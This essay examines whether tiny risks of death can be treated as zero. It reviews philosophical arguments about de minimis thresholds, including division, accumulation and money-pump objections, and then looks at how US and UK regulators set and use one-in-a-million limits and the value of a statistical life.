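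Weak evidence can also be a reason to ignore small probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates the case for rounding down objective chances from the case for rounding down probabilities that reflect only our ignorance. Nobody can tell whether the chance that the mugger is honest is one in a quadrillion or a billion times smaller, so it is reasonable not to stake much on a figure like that. By contrast, we can estimate many of the risks from aircraft and vaccines by counting deaths.

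I think the second and third claims are right and the first is wrong, at least for risks of death to identifiable groups of people. The standard objections to rounding down are that ignored risks add up and that the rule can make preferences circular. These are mostly objections to the first claim.

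## What goes wrong when small chances are rounded down to zero?

On the strict cutoff view, a person whose chance of death is small enough has no complaint. The main problem with this view is that risks below the cutoff can add up to a risk above it, and it is often unclear whether we should consider the separate risks or the total.

### Dividing one danger

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore any possibility with a chance below 3 in 1,000. Each missile has a 4 in 1,000 chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris faces one bad outcome with a chance of 4 in 1,000, so he must not fire. Doris faces two,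 each with a chance of 2 in 1,000, so she may ignore both and fire.

A risk of any size can be divided this way. A missile with a 99% chance of going astray would also pass the test if it might hit any of 1,000 buildings, each with a different number of people inside.

If we lower the cutoff whenever we describe the possibilities more finely, the offer of a prize can make a missile test wrong. Barrington's example is a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 3 in 1,000 chance of going astray, so he may fire. Suppose somebody now promises Morris a prize for a successful test, drawn at random from 1,000 different prizes. His chance of winning any particular prize is less than 1 in 1,000, so he must lower his cutoff to avoid ignoring every successful test. But then he can no longer ignore the chance of an accident, so he may not fire.

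For one person's complaint about a risk of death, a better repair is to treat every way of dying as the same outcome and compare the total probability with the cutoff, since it hardly matters to the victim which building the missile hits. Tail discounting also prevents a risk from being split into chances small enough to ignore.

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances either gives verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting the cutoff for ignoring a chance vary with the context doesn't help.

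Tail discounting can produce the extreme verdicts. Suppose we trim the best and worst thousandth of the probability, and a charity has two options:

- Option A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10²⁰ people, and otherwise saves 1,000.
- Option B has a chance of saving 10²⁰ people that is higher by one in a quadrillion, and otherwise saves nobody.

Trimming removes A's whole chance of the great success, leaving 1,000 lives. It leaves B with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10²⁰ people, or 100,000 lives on average. The charity must therefore accept what is essentially the mugger's offer, giving up 1,000 lives that it would almost certainly have saved for a one-in-a-quadrillion improvement in its odds.

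If we compare options in pairs and ignore any difference in risk below the cutoff, our rankings can form a circle, in which each option is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and somebody offers you a cent to accept an extra one-in-10-million chance of death. You ignore the risk and take the cent. After a thousand such trades, you have $10 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. That risk is 100 times the cutoff, so it counts when you compare your position directly with where you started, and $10 is too little to make up for it.

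The extreme verdicts depend on enormous prizes, so they matter little for individual complaints, since a person has only one life to lose. The circle is a more serious problem because it can arise with only a few cents and everyday risks at stake.

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* avoids the problem of division by basing the cutoff on how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than how probable it is. Suppose a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two kinds of asbestos, and we ignore chances below 1 in 15,000. We may then ignore each kind, but not the 1 in 10,000 chance that there is asbestos of some kind. Abnormality doesn't add up this way, because finding one kind or the other is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two. But the worst dangers are often the most abnormal, so Smith's cutoff could leave them out. An extreme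 level of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, is more abnormal than a moderate level and also more likely to kill the people in the house.

### A thousand risks to one person

Suppose a thousand factories each give the same neighbour a one-in-10-million chance of death, and any chance below one in a million is rounded down to zero. The neighbour then has no complaint against any single factory. But together the factories create a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the cutoff, so the neighbour surely has a complaint about having to live among all of them.

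In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) turns this into a paradox. If you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, it seems that you may do both. ("Whether or not" excludes cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but which explodes if you cut both.) Suppose a workshop has two machines, and each gives the same neighbour a 0.6-in-a-million chance of death. The owner may run either machine, because each risk is below the cutoff. But running both creates a risk of 1.2 in a million, which needs a justification that neither machine needed alone.

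Huemer was mainly criticizing theories with absolute prohibitions, such as Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Since courts can never be certain of guilt, such a theory has to let them disregard some level of doubt. One reply to the paradox is to limit the total risk each person may create, which would stop the workshop from running both machines. Huemer objects that such a limit would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of punishing an innocent person, and courts are so careful that each convict has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being innocent. After a million convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person is more than 99.99%.

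Giving each juror a separate budget also has odd results. One jury might be able to convict when 95% sure of guilt, while another would have to be 99% sure because it had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence.

Limiting the total risk that others can impose on each person over a lifetime seems more promising. The thousand factories would together have to stay within that limit. But the average American has about a 1 in 101 lifetime chance of dying in a motor-vehicle crash, so a limit that allowed for road traffic would have to be around 1%, or 10,000 times the cutoff. The last factory to open might also push the total over the limit even though it was no more dangerous than the first.

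More fundamentally, a budget removes the cutoff below which chances are treated as zero. If every small risk uses up some of the budget, then every small risk counts in proportion to its size. This is closer to proportional discounting with an upper limit than to a rule that ignores small chances.

### Paying for what you already have

Kosonen uses the same weakness to construct a money pump, a series of trades in which someone pays for something they could have kept for free. To put numbers on Kosonen's argument, suppose you ignore chances below 1 in 1,000 and otherwise go by expected winnings. You hold a lottery ticket with a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000.

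1. A trader tells you that, if your ticket wins, you will be able to exchange the $1,000 for a coin toss that pays $10,000 on heads and nothing on tails.
2. For 10 cents, the trader offers to replace your ticket now with one that has the same chance of winning $1,000 but doesn't come with the coin toss.
3. You think ahead. If you won, you would choose the coin toss, because it is worth $5,000 on average.
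4. Keeping your ticket therefore amounts to having a 0.75 in 1,000 chance of $10,000. This is below your cutoff, so you value it at nothing.
5. The new ticket's chance of winning is above your cutoff, and you value it at $1.50. You pay the 10 cents.

You could have had the same thing for free by keeping your ticket and turning down the coin toss. Someone who didn't ignore small chances would have valued the old ticket, with the coin toss, at $7.50 and kept it.

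You might avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse the coin toss and then sticking to your plan. Kosonen shows that sticking to plans in this way leads to something much worse in another case. Suppose you will almost certainly receive a dollar, but there is a 2 in 1,000 chance that you will instead have to choose between nothing and a gamble. The gamble has a 49% chance of killing you and a 51% chance of paying a dollar. Viewed in advance, a plan to take the gamble has only a 0.98 in 1,000 chance of killing you, which you ignore, and it makes you slightly more likely to get the dollar. So you resolve to take it. If the choice then arises, your plan requires you to accept a 49% chance of death for a 51% chance of a dollar.

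Monton answered a related objection by saying that we should evaluate similar choices together. Here that makes things worse, because you can ignore the chance of death only if you evaluate the whole plan in advance. Kosonen also considers people who never think ahead about their later choices. The original money pump doesn't work on them, but another one, with the trades in a different order, does.

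Kosonen notes that money pumps work against people who maximize expected utility with no upper limit on it, as well as people who ignore small chances. But the gamble for a dollar is a terrible choice even if no trader profits from it, and I find it the most damaging of these cases.

### Eight hundred deaths

A one-in-10-million risk of death to each of 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths. If risks below one in a million count as zero, nobody has a complaint against being exposed to it, so adding up everyone's complaints also gives zero.

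In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists ignoring small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He allows that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but says a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million people. He adds that small chances matter when people take them many times, because large numbers "roughly cancel out the smallness of the chance." Suppose 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. We should then expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

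Parfit had made the engineering argument a few years earlier in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a philosophy journal. He was replying to essays claiming that utilitarians should ignore tiny chances, which would leave them with no reason to vote. He put the chance of one vote deciding an American presidential election at one in 100 million, in a country of 200 million people. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is then twice the benefit the victory would bring to the average American, so voting is worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

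These calculations add up benefits and harms to different people. A contractualist who rejects such adding can't use them against the cutoff view, because each of the 8 billion people has only a trivial complaint under proportional discounting too. As with the factory's dial, the two views differ only when nobody has a competing interest. In that case, the strict cutoff view implies that nobody has a complaint against killing 800 people for no reason.

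Huemer gives a more extreme example. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person, but smaller risks are acceptable if they do enough good. Joe, a soldier in a just war, has three ways to end it. Each would save many more lives than it would take.

| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
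| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The rule forbids only the shooting. If Joe had to choose between the shooting and the missile, he would have to destroy a city.

To avoid this, defenders of a cutoff might apply it to the chance that the policy as a whole will kill anybody. The cutoff would then not permit Joe to destroy a city, since innocent deaths would be certain. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, agree that any sensible threshold must depend on how many people are at risk. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of death for each person would mean about 100 million deaths among 10²⁰ people. But they argue that applying the cutoff to whole policies leads to a dilemma about where a policy ends.

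Suppose a chemical gives each of 80 million people a one-in-10-million chance of death, and the country has 800 districts of 100,000 people each. Each district council finds only a 1% chance that the chemical will kill anyone in its district. If the councils treat that chance as negligible, they will all approve the chemical, although it is more than 99.9% certain to kill someone in the country. The national government, assessing the same chemical, would expect eight deaths.

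Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the decision should be made for the whole population. That population includes people who will encounter the chemical in the future, and the total risk depends on which other chemicals the government will approve. No regulator can know all this. The rule was supposed to save officials the trouble of studying small risks, but applying it this way would require them to study all those risks together.

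### Where to draw the line

Lundgren and Stefánsson, following Martin Peterson, ask why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. If 8 billion people face the risk, the two levels differ by only 0.08 expected deaths. But if the cutoff lies between them, crossing it raises the number of expected deaths that count from zero to about 8,000.

Peterson himself answers that the limit is vague. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, yet some people are clearly bald. In the same way, some risks may be clearly negligible even if nobody can say exactly where negligible risks end. We could make this more precise by letting the strength of a complaint grow gradually with the risk, perhaps from zero at 0.5 in a million to its full proportional strength at 2 in a million. Within that range, an extra chance of death would count for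 only about a third more than under proportional discounting.

I think this answers the objection about arbitrariness reasonably well, but it doesn't solve the problem of accumulation. A chance of one in 10 million is well below the whole vague range, so the thousand factories and the 800 deaths are as much of a problem as before.

### A rule of thumb

Perhaps the cutoff is just a way for busy people to avoid spending time on trivial risks, rather than a claim about what matters. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has explored this defence. On this view, the ignored risks do count, but we usually do better by not calculating them.

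Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that the cutoff works even as a rule of thumb. Applying it district by district can miss a practically certain death, and applying it to everyone saves no work. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) return to the question in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, a reply to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice.

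I think these doubts go too far. An official can multiply a risk by the number of people exposed, or guess roughly how many similar risks there are, in a few seconds and without predicting every future chemical. A rule based on that total would sometimes be wrong, but so would an official who tried to study everything and ran out of time. However, the rule would be about expected deaths, not the size of each person's risk.

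We also have to drop a rule of thumb for ignoring small chances once we have the relevant information. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a risk analyst ranking two playground paints by their health effects. The paints are the same except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst ignores that risk, the paints rank equally, although the safer one is plainly better and choosing it has no downside.

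Monton suggests using ignored risks to break ties. This gives the right answer about the paint, but it helps only when the options are otherwise equal. Barrington imagines a clinician with two doses of a vaccine. The clear one has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The clinician added a chemical to the other, just to watch it turn bright pink, and this raised its chance of killing the patient to one in a million. Both risks are below the clinician's cutoff of 1 in 500,000. If the doses are otherwise equal, the tie-breaker favours the clear one. But if the pink dose is slightly easier to reach, there is no longer a tie, and the clinician is allowed to choose it for that reason, even though it is a hundred times as likely to kill the patient.

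## Where do safety regulators draw the line for one person's risk of death?

Many safety regulators use a written numerical threshold to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. The best known is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if they consider it too small to require action, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

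### How one in a million came about

The one-in-a-million threshold started out as one in 100 million. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, Mantel and Bryan (1961) wanted to find safe doses of chemicals that cause cancer in animals, but no experiment can prove a dose perfectly safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, since a risk of that size would leave all 100 mice tumour-free in about one of every hundred experiments. Showing directly that the risk is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million mice.

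They suggested choosing a tiny risk, calling it "virtual safety", and estimating which dose would produce it. They chose one in 100 million, a figure they described as arbitrary. To be cautious, they started from the highest risk consistent with the experiment and assumed that risk falls only slowly as the dose falls. After a clean result in 100 mice, the safe dose is 1/8,300 of the dose tested.

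In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer, but it later let farmers give cancer-causing drugs to livestock as long as "no residue" remained in the meat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to define "no residue" as an amount that poses almost no risk, so it needed a figure for that risk. *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) reports that the FDA proposed a lifetime risk of one in 100 million in 1973, then relaxed this to one in a million in 1977.

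FDA's explanations appear in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a collection of extracts from its notices. Officials thought the stricter figure ruled out useful drugs without doing much for public health. They wanted the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer. Outsiders had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. In 1979 FDA admitted that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000", and it chose 1 in 1 million, the more cautious of the two. The rule was still in force in August 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), FDA assumes that a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk in test animals means no significant increase in risk for people who eat the meat.

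The one-in-a-million limit was a compromise between caution and the interests of farmers and drug makers. Nobody in this history argued that a person's complaint disappears at that level of risk. The limit's meaning also changed as its use spread. FDA had in mind about 200 million Americans who ate meat, so a risk exactly at its limit would mean 200 cancers over their lifetimes, or about three a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later applied the same number to the person most exposed to a source of pollution, who may be a hypothetical resident at the factory fence. If 5,000 people live near the factory, a one-in-a-million risk to each of them means 0.005 cancers over their lifetimes.

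### The benzene decision

In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, tried to reduce exposure to carcinogens as far as technology and employers' finances allowed, without first assessing how dangerous the existing exposure was. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical found in petrol. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains that, under the ruling, OSHA could regulate benzene only if it found a significant risk of harm. This pushed agencies to put numbers on risks before acting.

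Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, said that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk of fatal cancer significant, but that a one-in-a-billion risk clearly could not be considered significant. He said nothing about risks in between. His two examples are closer than they look, because the first risk came from regularly breathing petrol fumes and the second from a single drink of chlorinated water. Five such drinks a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks, which adds up to a risk of roughly 1 in 8,000.

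OSHA turned Stevens's remark into a benchmark and has generally treated a risk of one in a thousand as significant. Trade unions objected that officials and industry lawyers were using it as a de minimis level, which left workers without help against smaller risks. Others read it as an upper limit. Korchevskiy's *The Safety Threshold*, a 2023 column for workplace hygienists, overstates what Stevens said by claiming the Court held that risks above one in a thousand should not be tolerated.

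Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, argued that because nobody could yet calculate the risk from benzene, requiring OSHA to show that the risk was significant would leave workers to bear the uncertainty. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with striking down the limit, but for a different reason. He thought Congress had faced a choice between letting officials balance workers' lives against industry's resources and telling them to put life above almost everything else, and had avoided it by requiring protection only "to the extent feasible".

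### Whose risk, and for how long?

The next table lists some of the main limits. Most of the American ones come from Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007). The upper limit for air pollution and the nuclear cancer goal come from Sadowitz and Graham. The British limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001 and still refers its inspectors to. The last column converts the limits to a lifetime chance so that they can be compared, assuming 70 years of exposure for the public and 45 for workers under the British limit.

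| Limit | Level | Person it protects | Lifetime chance, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act, section 112: EPA need not consider stricter standards | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | Most exposed person | 1 |
| US Clean Air Act, section 112: EPA acts regardless of cost | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | Most exposed person | 100 |
| US waste sites: no clean-up required | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | Person with the highest exposure reasonably expected | 1 |
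| US workplace carcinogens: OSHA does not regulate well below this | 1 in 1,000 per lifetime | Worker exposed for a whole career | 1,000 |
| US nuclear safety goal: prompt death in an accident | 1 in 2 million per year | Average person near the plant | 35 |
| US nuclear safety goal: cancer | 2 in 1 million per year | People within 10 miles | 140 |
| UK: risk is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million per year | Workers and public | 70 |
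| UK: risk is intolerable for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Exposed member of the public | 7,000 |
| UK: risk is intolerable for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | Exposed worker | 44,000 |

"One in a million" allows 70 times as much risk in Britain as under the American air-pollution rule, because the British figure is per year and the American one is per lifetime. It also matters whose risk is measured, because a plant can meet a goal for the average neighbour while exposing those nearest the fence to much more risk.

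In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its goal for prompt death relative to other accidents, deciding that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people already face. That existing risk was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal was 1 in 2 million a year. The goal therefore depends on dangers unrelated to nuclear power, and if American roads became deadlier, the permitted risk from reactors would rise too.

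### Three bands of risk

Most of the American rules mark the point where an agency starts to act. HSE uses two lines, which divide risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major chemical accident could happen, traces them to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations:

- Above the upper line, the risk is unacceptable, and HSE will not normally allow the activity whatever its benefits. This line is a tolerability limit.
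- Between the lines, the risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the safety it buys.
- Below the lower line, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for more.

British employers must take any reasonably practicable precaution even against risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" band, so the factory in the earlier example would still have to turn its dial. Although the bottom band resembles the cutoff view, HSE's position is therefore closer to the more modest claim that such risks are rarely worth an inspector's time.

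In the middle band, officials weigh the size of the risk against the burden of reducing it, as proportional discounting recommends. They also add up the benefits to everyone a precaution protects, which a contractualist who rejects aggregation would not do.

The upper line is harder to match to any of the three answers. Under proportional discounting, a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 gives a worker a complaint only 10% stronger than a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a strong enough complaint on the other side could outweigh either. Comparing complaints one by one does rule out some large risks, but the limit depends on what other people would lose. HSE's limit is the same for every industry. Its limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, which fits the reasoning behind the flight-path example, since members of the public often bear a risk for other people's benefit without being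 paid for it.

Defenders of the full-weight view will like the bands least. An industry with 200,000 workers, each facing slightly less than a 1 in 1,000 risk, would kill nearly 200 of them a year and stay in the middle band. A workshop with ten workers, each facing a 1 in 500 risk, would be over the limit, although it would kill somebody only about once in 50 years. (HSE has separate criteria for accidents that could kill many people at once.)

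A stricter limit does not always mean better protection. When NRC and EPA compared their policies in 1993, NRC accepted a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000, and EPA about 1 in 10,000. But EPA tended to set ambitious limits and then grant exemptions, while NRC set looser limits and required plants to do better where practical. The agencies concluded that the two approaches had largely the same effect.

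### What agencies did in 132 cases

All these limits apply to one person's risk, regardless of how many people face it. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, gives the example of a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. We should expect one death every thousand years if 1,000 people face that risk, but 230 deaths every year if all 230 million people then living in the United States face it. An agency that looked only at individual risk would treat both cases the same, although preventing 230 deaths a year plainly justifies more effort than preventing one every thousand years.

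In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions on chemicals and radiation that can cause cancer, and recorded the risk estimate officials had when they made each decision. Agencies acted on every chemical that gave the most exposed member of the public a lifetime cancer risk above 4 in 1,000. Apart from one FDA decision, they never acted on risks below 1 in 1 million.

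What happened between these levels depended partly on the total number of cancers that officials expected:

| | Few cancers expected in total | Whole US population exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Between the two lines, agencies decided mainly on cost. They regulated a substance if doing so would cost less than about $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not. Above the upper line, they regulated regardless of cost.

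In one of the cases, EPA considered whether to regulate plants that process phosphorus and release natural radioactivity. The most exposed neighbours had a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a thousand. EPA said it might well have regulated the plants if that risk had been the only consideration, but it expected very few cancers in total and decided against it.

Agencies therefore took the number of people exposed into account, but much less than someone who counts expected deaths would. In a town of 10,000 people, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 means one expected cancer. In a national population of 230 million, a risk of 1 in 1 million means 230. The national population is 23,000 times as large as the town's, so an agency that cared only about the total would have set its cutoff for ignoring a risk 23,000 times lower for the nation. The actual cutoff was only 100 times lower. An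 agency that cared only about individual risk would have used the same cutoff for both.

There are reasons not to read too much into this pattern. The risks are upper estimates, and some are very loose. FDA put the toll from saccharin, an artificial sweetener, at somewhere between zero and 1,200 deaths a year. The $2 million figure rests on only 23 chemicals. Nearly all the decisions that show the effect of population come from the Reagan administration, and Travis and colleagues report that before 1980 officials generally ignored risks below one in a million however many people faced them. They were nevertheless surprised by how consistent the agencies had been. Sadowitz and Graham, who examined written limits instead of individual decisions, found no coherent policy eight years later. Levels anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million had some official role. (EPA recommended action against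 radon in homes only at a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100.)

### Would an ideal official use a cutoff?

Adler, a legal scholar, argues that none of the main moral theories implies that an ideal official should use a de minimis level. By an ideal official, he means someone who may be uncertain about the facts but can do any calculation instantly and always tries to do what is right.

The case is simplest for theories that tell us to bring about the best results. Let *p* be the chance that a policy kills a particular person. The policy's expected value is then:

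*p* × (value if the person dies) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the person does not die).

As *p* falls, the death counts for less, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. This remains true if we care only about health, or give extra weight to people who are badly off. A rule that ignores small values of *p* may nearly always give the same answer as the formula. When the two differ, the rule is wrong, and an official who can apply the formula effortlessly has no reason to accept those errors.

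Theories of rights seem to offer better support for a cutoff, because it is natural to think that people wrong you only if they put you in real danger. Like Smith, Adler responds with a game of Russian roulette, but his is played with a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills you, the player has surely wronged you. Perhaps a cutoff should cover only useful activities such as driving, which people don't do in order to endanger others. Adler replies that an activity's usefulness can justify overriding a right, but doesn't show that the right never existed.

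A chemical might be harmless except to people with a very rare mutation, whom it kills early. A second version might also kill them early but make them much healthier while they live. If risks below a cutoff don't count, a polluter who releases either version does nothing wrong, even though only the second gives its victims anything in return.

Another example compares two industrial processes. One saves $70 million a year, kills ten people a year and gives some neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The other is a hundred times smaller, saving $700,000, causing 0.1 expected deaths and creating a one-in-a-million risk. Both save $7 million per expected death. If that is not enough to justify the larger process, it is hard to see why it should be enough to justify the smaller one. A cutoff just above one in a million would permit the smaller process without any justification.

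Some people defend ignoring small risks by arguing that we all impose them on each other. Adler answers that the benefit I get from driving compensates me for the danger from your car, not the danger my car poses to you. Exposing everyone to the same risk would not justify a practice that did nobody much good.

In the last group of theories, the right policy is the one people would agree to. If they would each maximize their own expected well-being, they would use a version of the formula above. John Rawls instead has them choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This is almost the opposite of a cutoff, since the worst outcome counts fully however improbable it is. Adler leaves open what follows from theories like Scanlon's, in which people are not purely self-interested and choose general principles. But a strict cutoff does badly in those theories too, as the example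 of the policy that kills 800 people for no reason showed.

### Limited time and imperfect officials

Officials can't do all this arithmetic in practice, and Adler accepts that they may need shortcuts. An agency might estimate the risk to the most exposed person and carry out a full study only if that risk is above some level. If the estimate is easy to make and most chemicals fall below that level, the agency saves a great deal of work.

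Adler concludes that some cutoffs are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for identifying them. A cutoff of one in ten would obviously be too high. But to find out whether a particular cutoff saves enough effort to make up for its mistakes, we would have to compare its results with those of the full studies it was meant to avoid.

This is a difficulty for a single decision, but an agency makes thousands of them. It could fully study a sample of the chemicals that fall below its cutoff, see how many expected deaths it would have missed, and adjust the cutoff for the rest. The sample would not have to be large, and the agency would need to repeat this only occasionally.

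Adler doubts that a fixed number would do much to restrain officials who are lazy or too friendly with industry. Anyone can check whether a car is going faster than 55 miles per hour, but checking whether a lifetime cancer risk is above one in a million requires a long and disputable analysis. For saccharin, an official could have defended any estimate from no deaths to 1,200 a year.

### The regulators' reasons

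The FDA relaxed its limit mainly to let farmers use beneficial drugs. Adler's reply about usefulness applies here. A drug's benefit is a reason to weigh that benefit against the risk, but the one-in-a-million rule allows a nearly useless drug as easily as a valuable one.

Weinberg argues in *Science and Its Limits* that because people have always lived with some natural radiation and have survived as a species, a small addition should be acceptable. He and his colleague Howard Adler suggested ignoring additions of up to about 20 millirems a year, which is roughly how much the natural level varies. Using Sadowitz and Graham's figures for radiation, this would create a lifetime cancer risk of about 6 in 10,000. If all 230 million Americans had received that dose, about 2,000 a year would have developed cancer as a result. The survival of the species shows only that natural radiation doesn't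 kill most of us, and the deaths it already causes don't justify killing more people. Weinberg also had a better, practical reason. He thought that without some agreed level, people would argue forever about effects that nobody can measure.

Public opposition can keep regulators from adopting a threshold. In 1990 NRC proposed treating 10 millirems of radiation a year from former nuclear sites as "below regulatory concern". It estimated that this dose carried a yearly cancer risk of about 5 in a million. The public objected, and NRC never adopted the policy.

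The strongest practical reason for a cutoff comes from Mantel and Bryan, who warned that insisting on absolute safety can lead to less of it. Since nobody can prove a chemical absolutely safe, officials end up accepting a test on 100 animals that finds no harm, even though the risk could be as high as 4.5%. If they have to meet a tiny but positive risk limit instead, they must set the dose far lower. A cutoff can also make an unworkable law usable. Congress had demanded that food additives pose no cancer risk at all, so officials couldn't weigh anything against even the smallest risk. The FDA and EPA treated a one-in-a-million risk as zero for colourings and for pesticide residues in processed food, until courts ruled in 1987 and 1992 that the law allowed no such exception. Under a law like that, a cutoff may come closer to sensible weighing than anything else officials could do, but a better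 law would let them weigh the risks openly.

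## What does it mean to put a price on a small chance of death?

To weigh a risk openly, officials have to compare it with the cost of removing it. That cost is usually in dollars, so many governments put a dollar figure on the risk too. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying, expressed per expected death.

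EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* derives it with an example. Ask each of 100,000 people how much they would pay to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and suppose the average answer is $100. Lowering everyone's risk by that much prevents one death on average, and the group would pay:

$100 × 100,000 = $10 million.

The VSL is therefore $10 million, although nobody in the group has offered to pay that much. EPA warns that the figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. The agency has proposed a new name, because the old one can suggest a choice between money and someone's life. The agency would also state the value per one-in-a-million chance of death, or micromort, which is $10 when the VSL is $10 million.

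### Proportional discounting in dollars

The VSL combines proportional discounting with aggregation and measures the result in money. If the VSL is *V*, a chance of death *p* counts as a loss of *p* × *V* to the person who faces it. If *n* people face it, the total loss is *n* × *p* × *V*, or expected deaths multiplied by *V*. If *V* is $10 million, a policy that gives 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death counts as a loss of $10 to each person and $80 billion in total.

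With the roulette wheel over California, the risk to each of the 40 million residents is valued at only 25 cents, but the total is $10 million, so the government should spare California unless saving Bob Johnson's leg is worth more than that. People who reject adding up losses across people will reject this use of the value of a statistical life (VSL), whatever the figure is.

Unlike *H*, the complaint against certain death, *V* is a rate of exchange between money and small risks and depends partly on how much money the person has.

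### Dangerous jobs and surveys

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* is the best-known early defence of this approach. Economists had often valued a life by the earnings lost when someone died, which gives a retired person's life almost no value. Schelling proposed asking instead what a reduction in risk is worth to the people who would benefit from it. He also distinguished individual lives from statistical ones. Strangers will send money to pay for a six-year-old girl's operation, but few will mind if a lack of hospital funding slightly raises the number of preventable deaths.

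Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from wages and surveys. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives a VSL of $10 million. In practice, dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, workers may misjudge the danger, and those who accept it may mind it less than other people do. Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk, but the answers are hypothetical, and few people have a clear sense of what avoiding a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth to them.

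EPA's central estimate, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from 21 wage studies and five surveys. The agency adjusts it for inflation and rising incomes but, according to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, hasn't updated it with new research since 1997. EPA (2024) concedes in its guidelines that some of the underlying data are old and may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income".

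Other American agencies use figures close to each other. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' figure for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. A rule that costs $10 million for each death it is expected to prevent would pass at the central figure and fail at the low one. The choice of method can also look political. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its two-year-old VSL guidance in February, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation.

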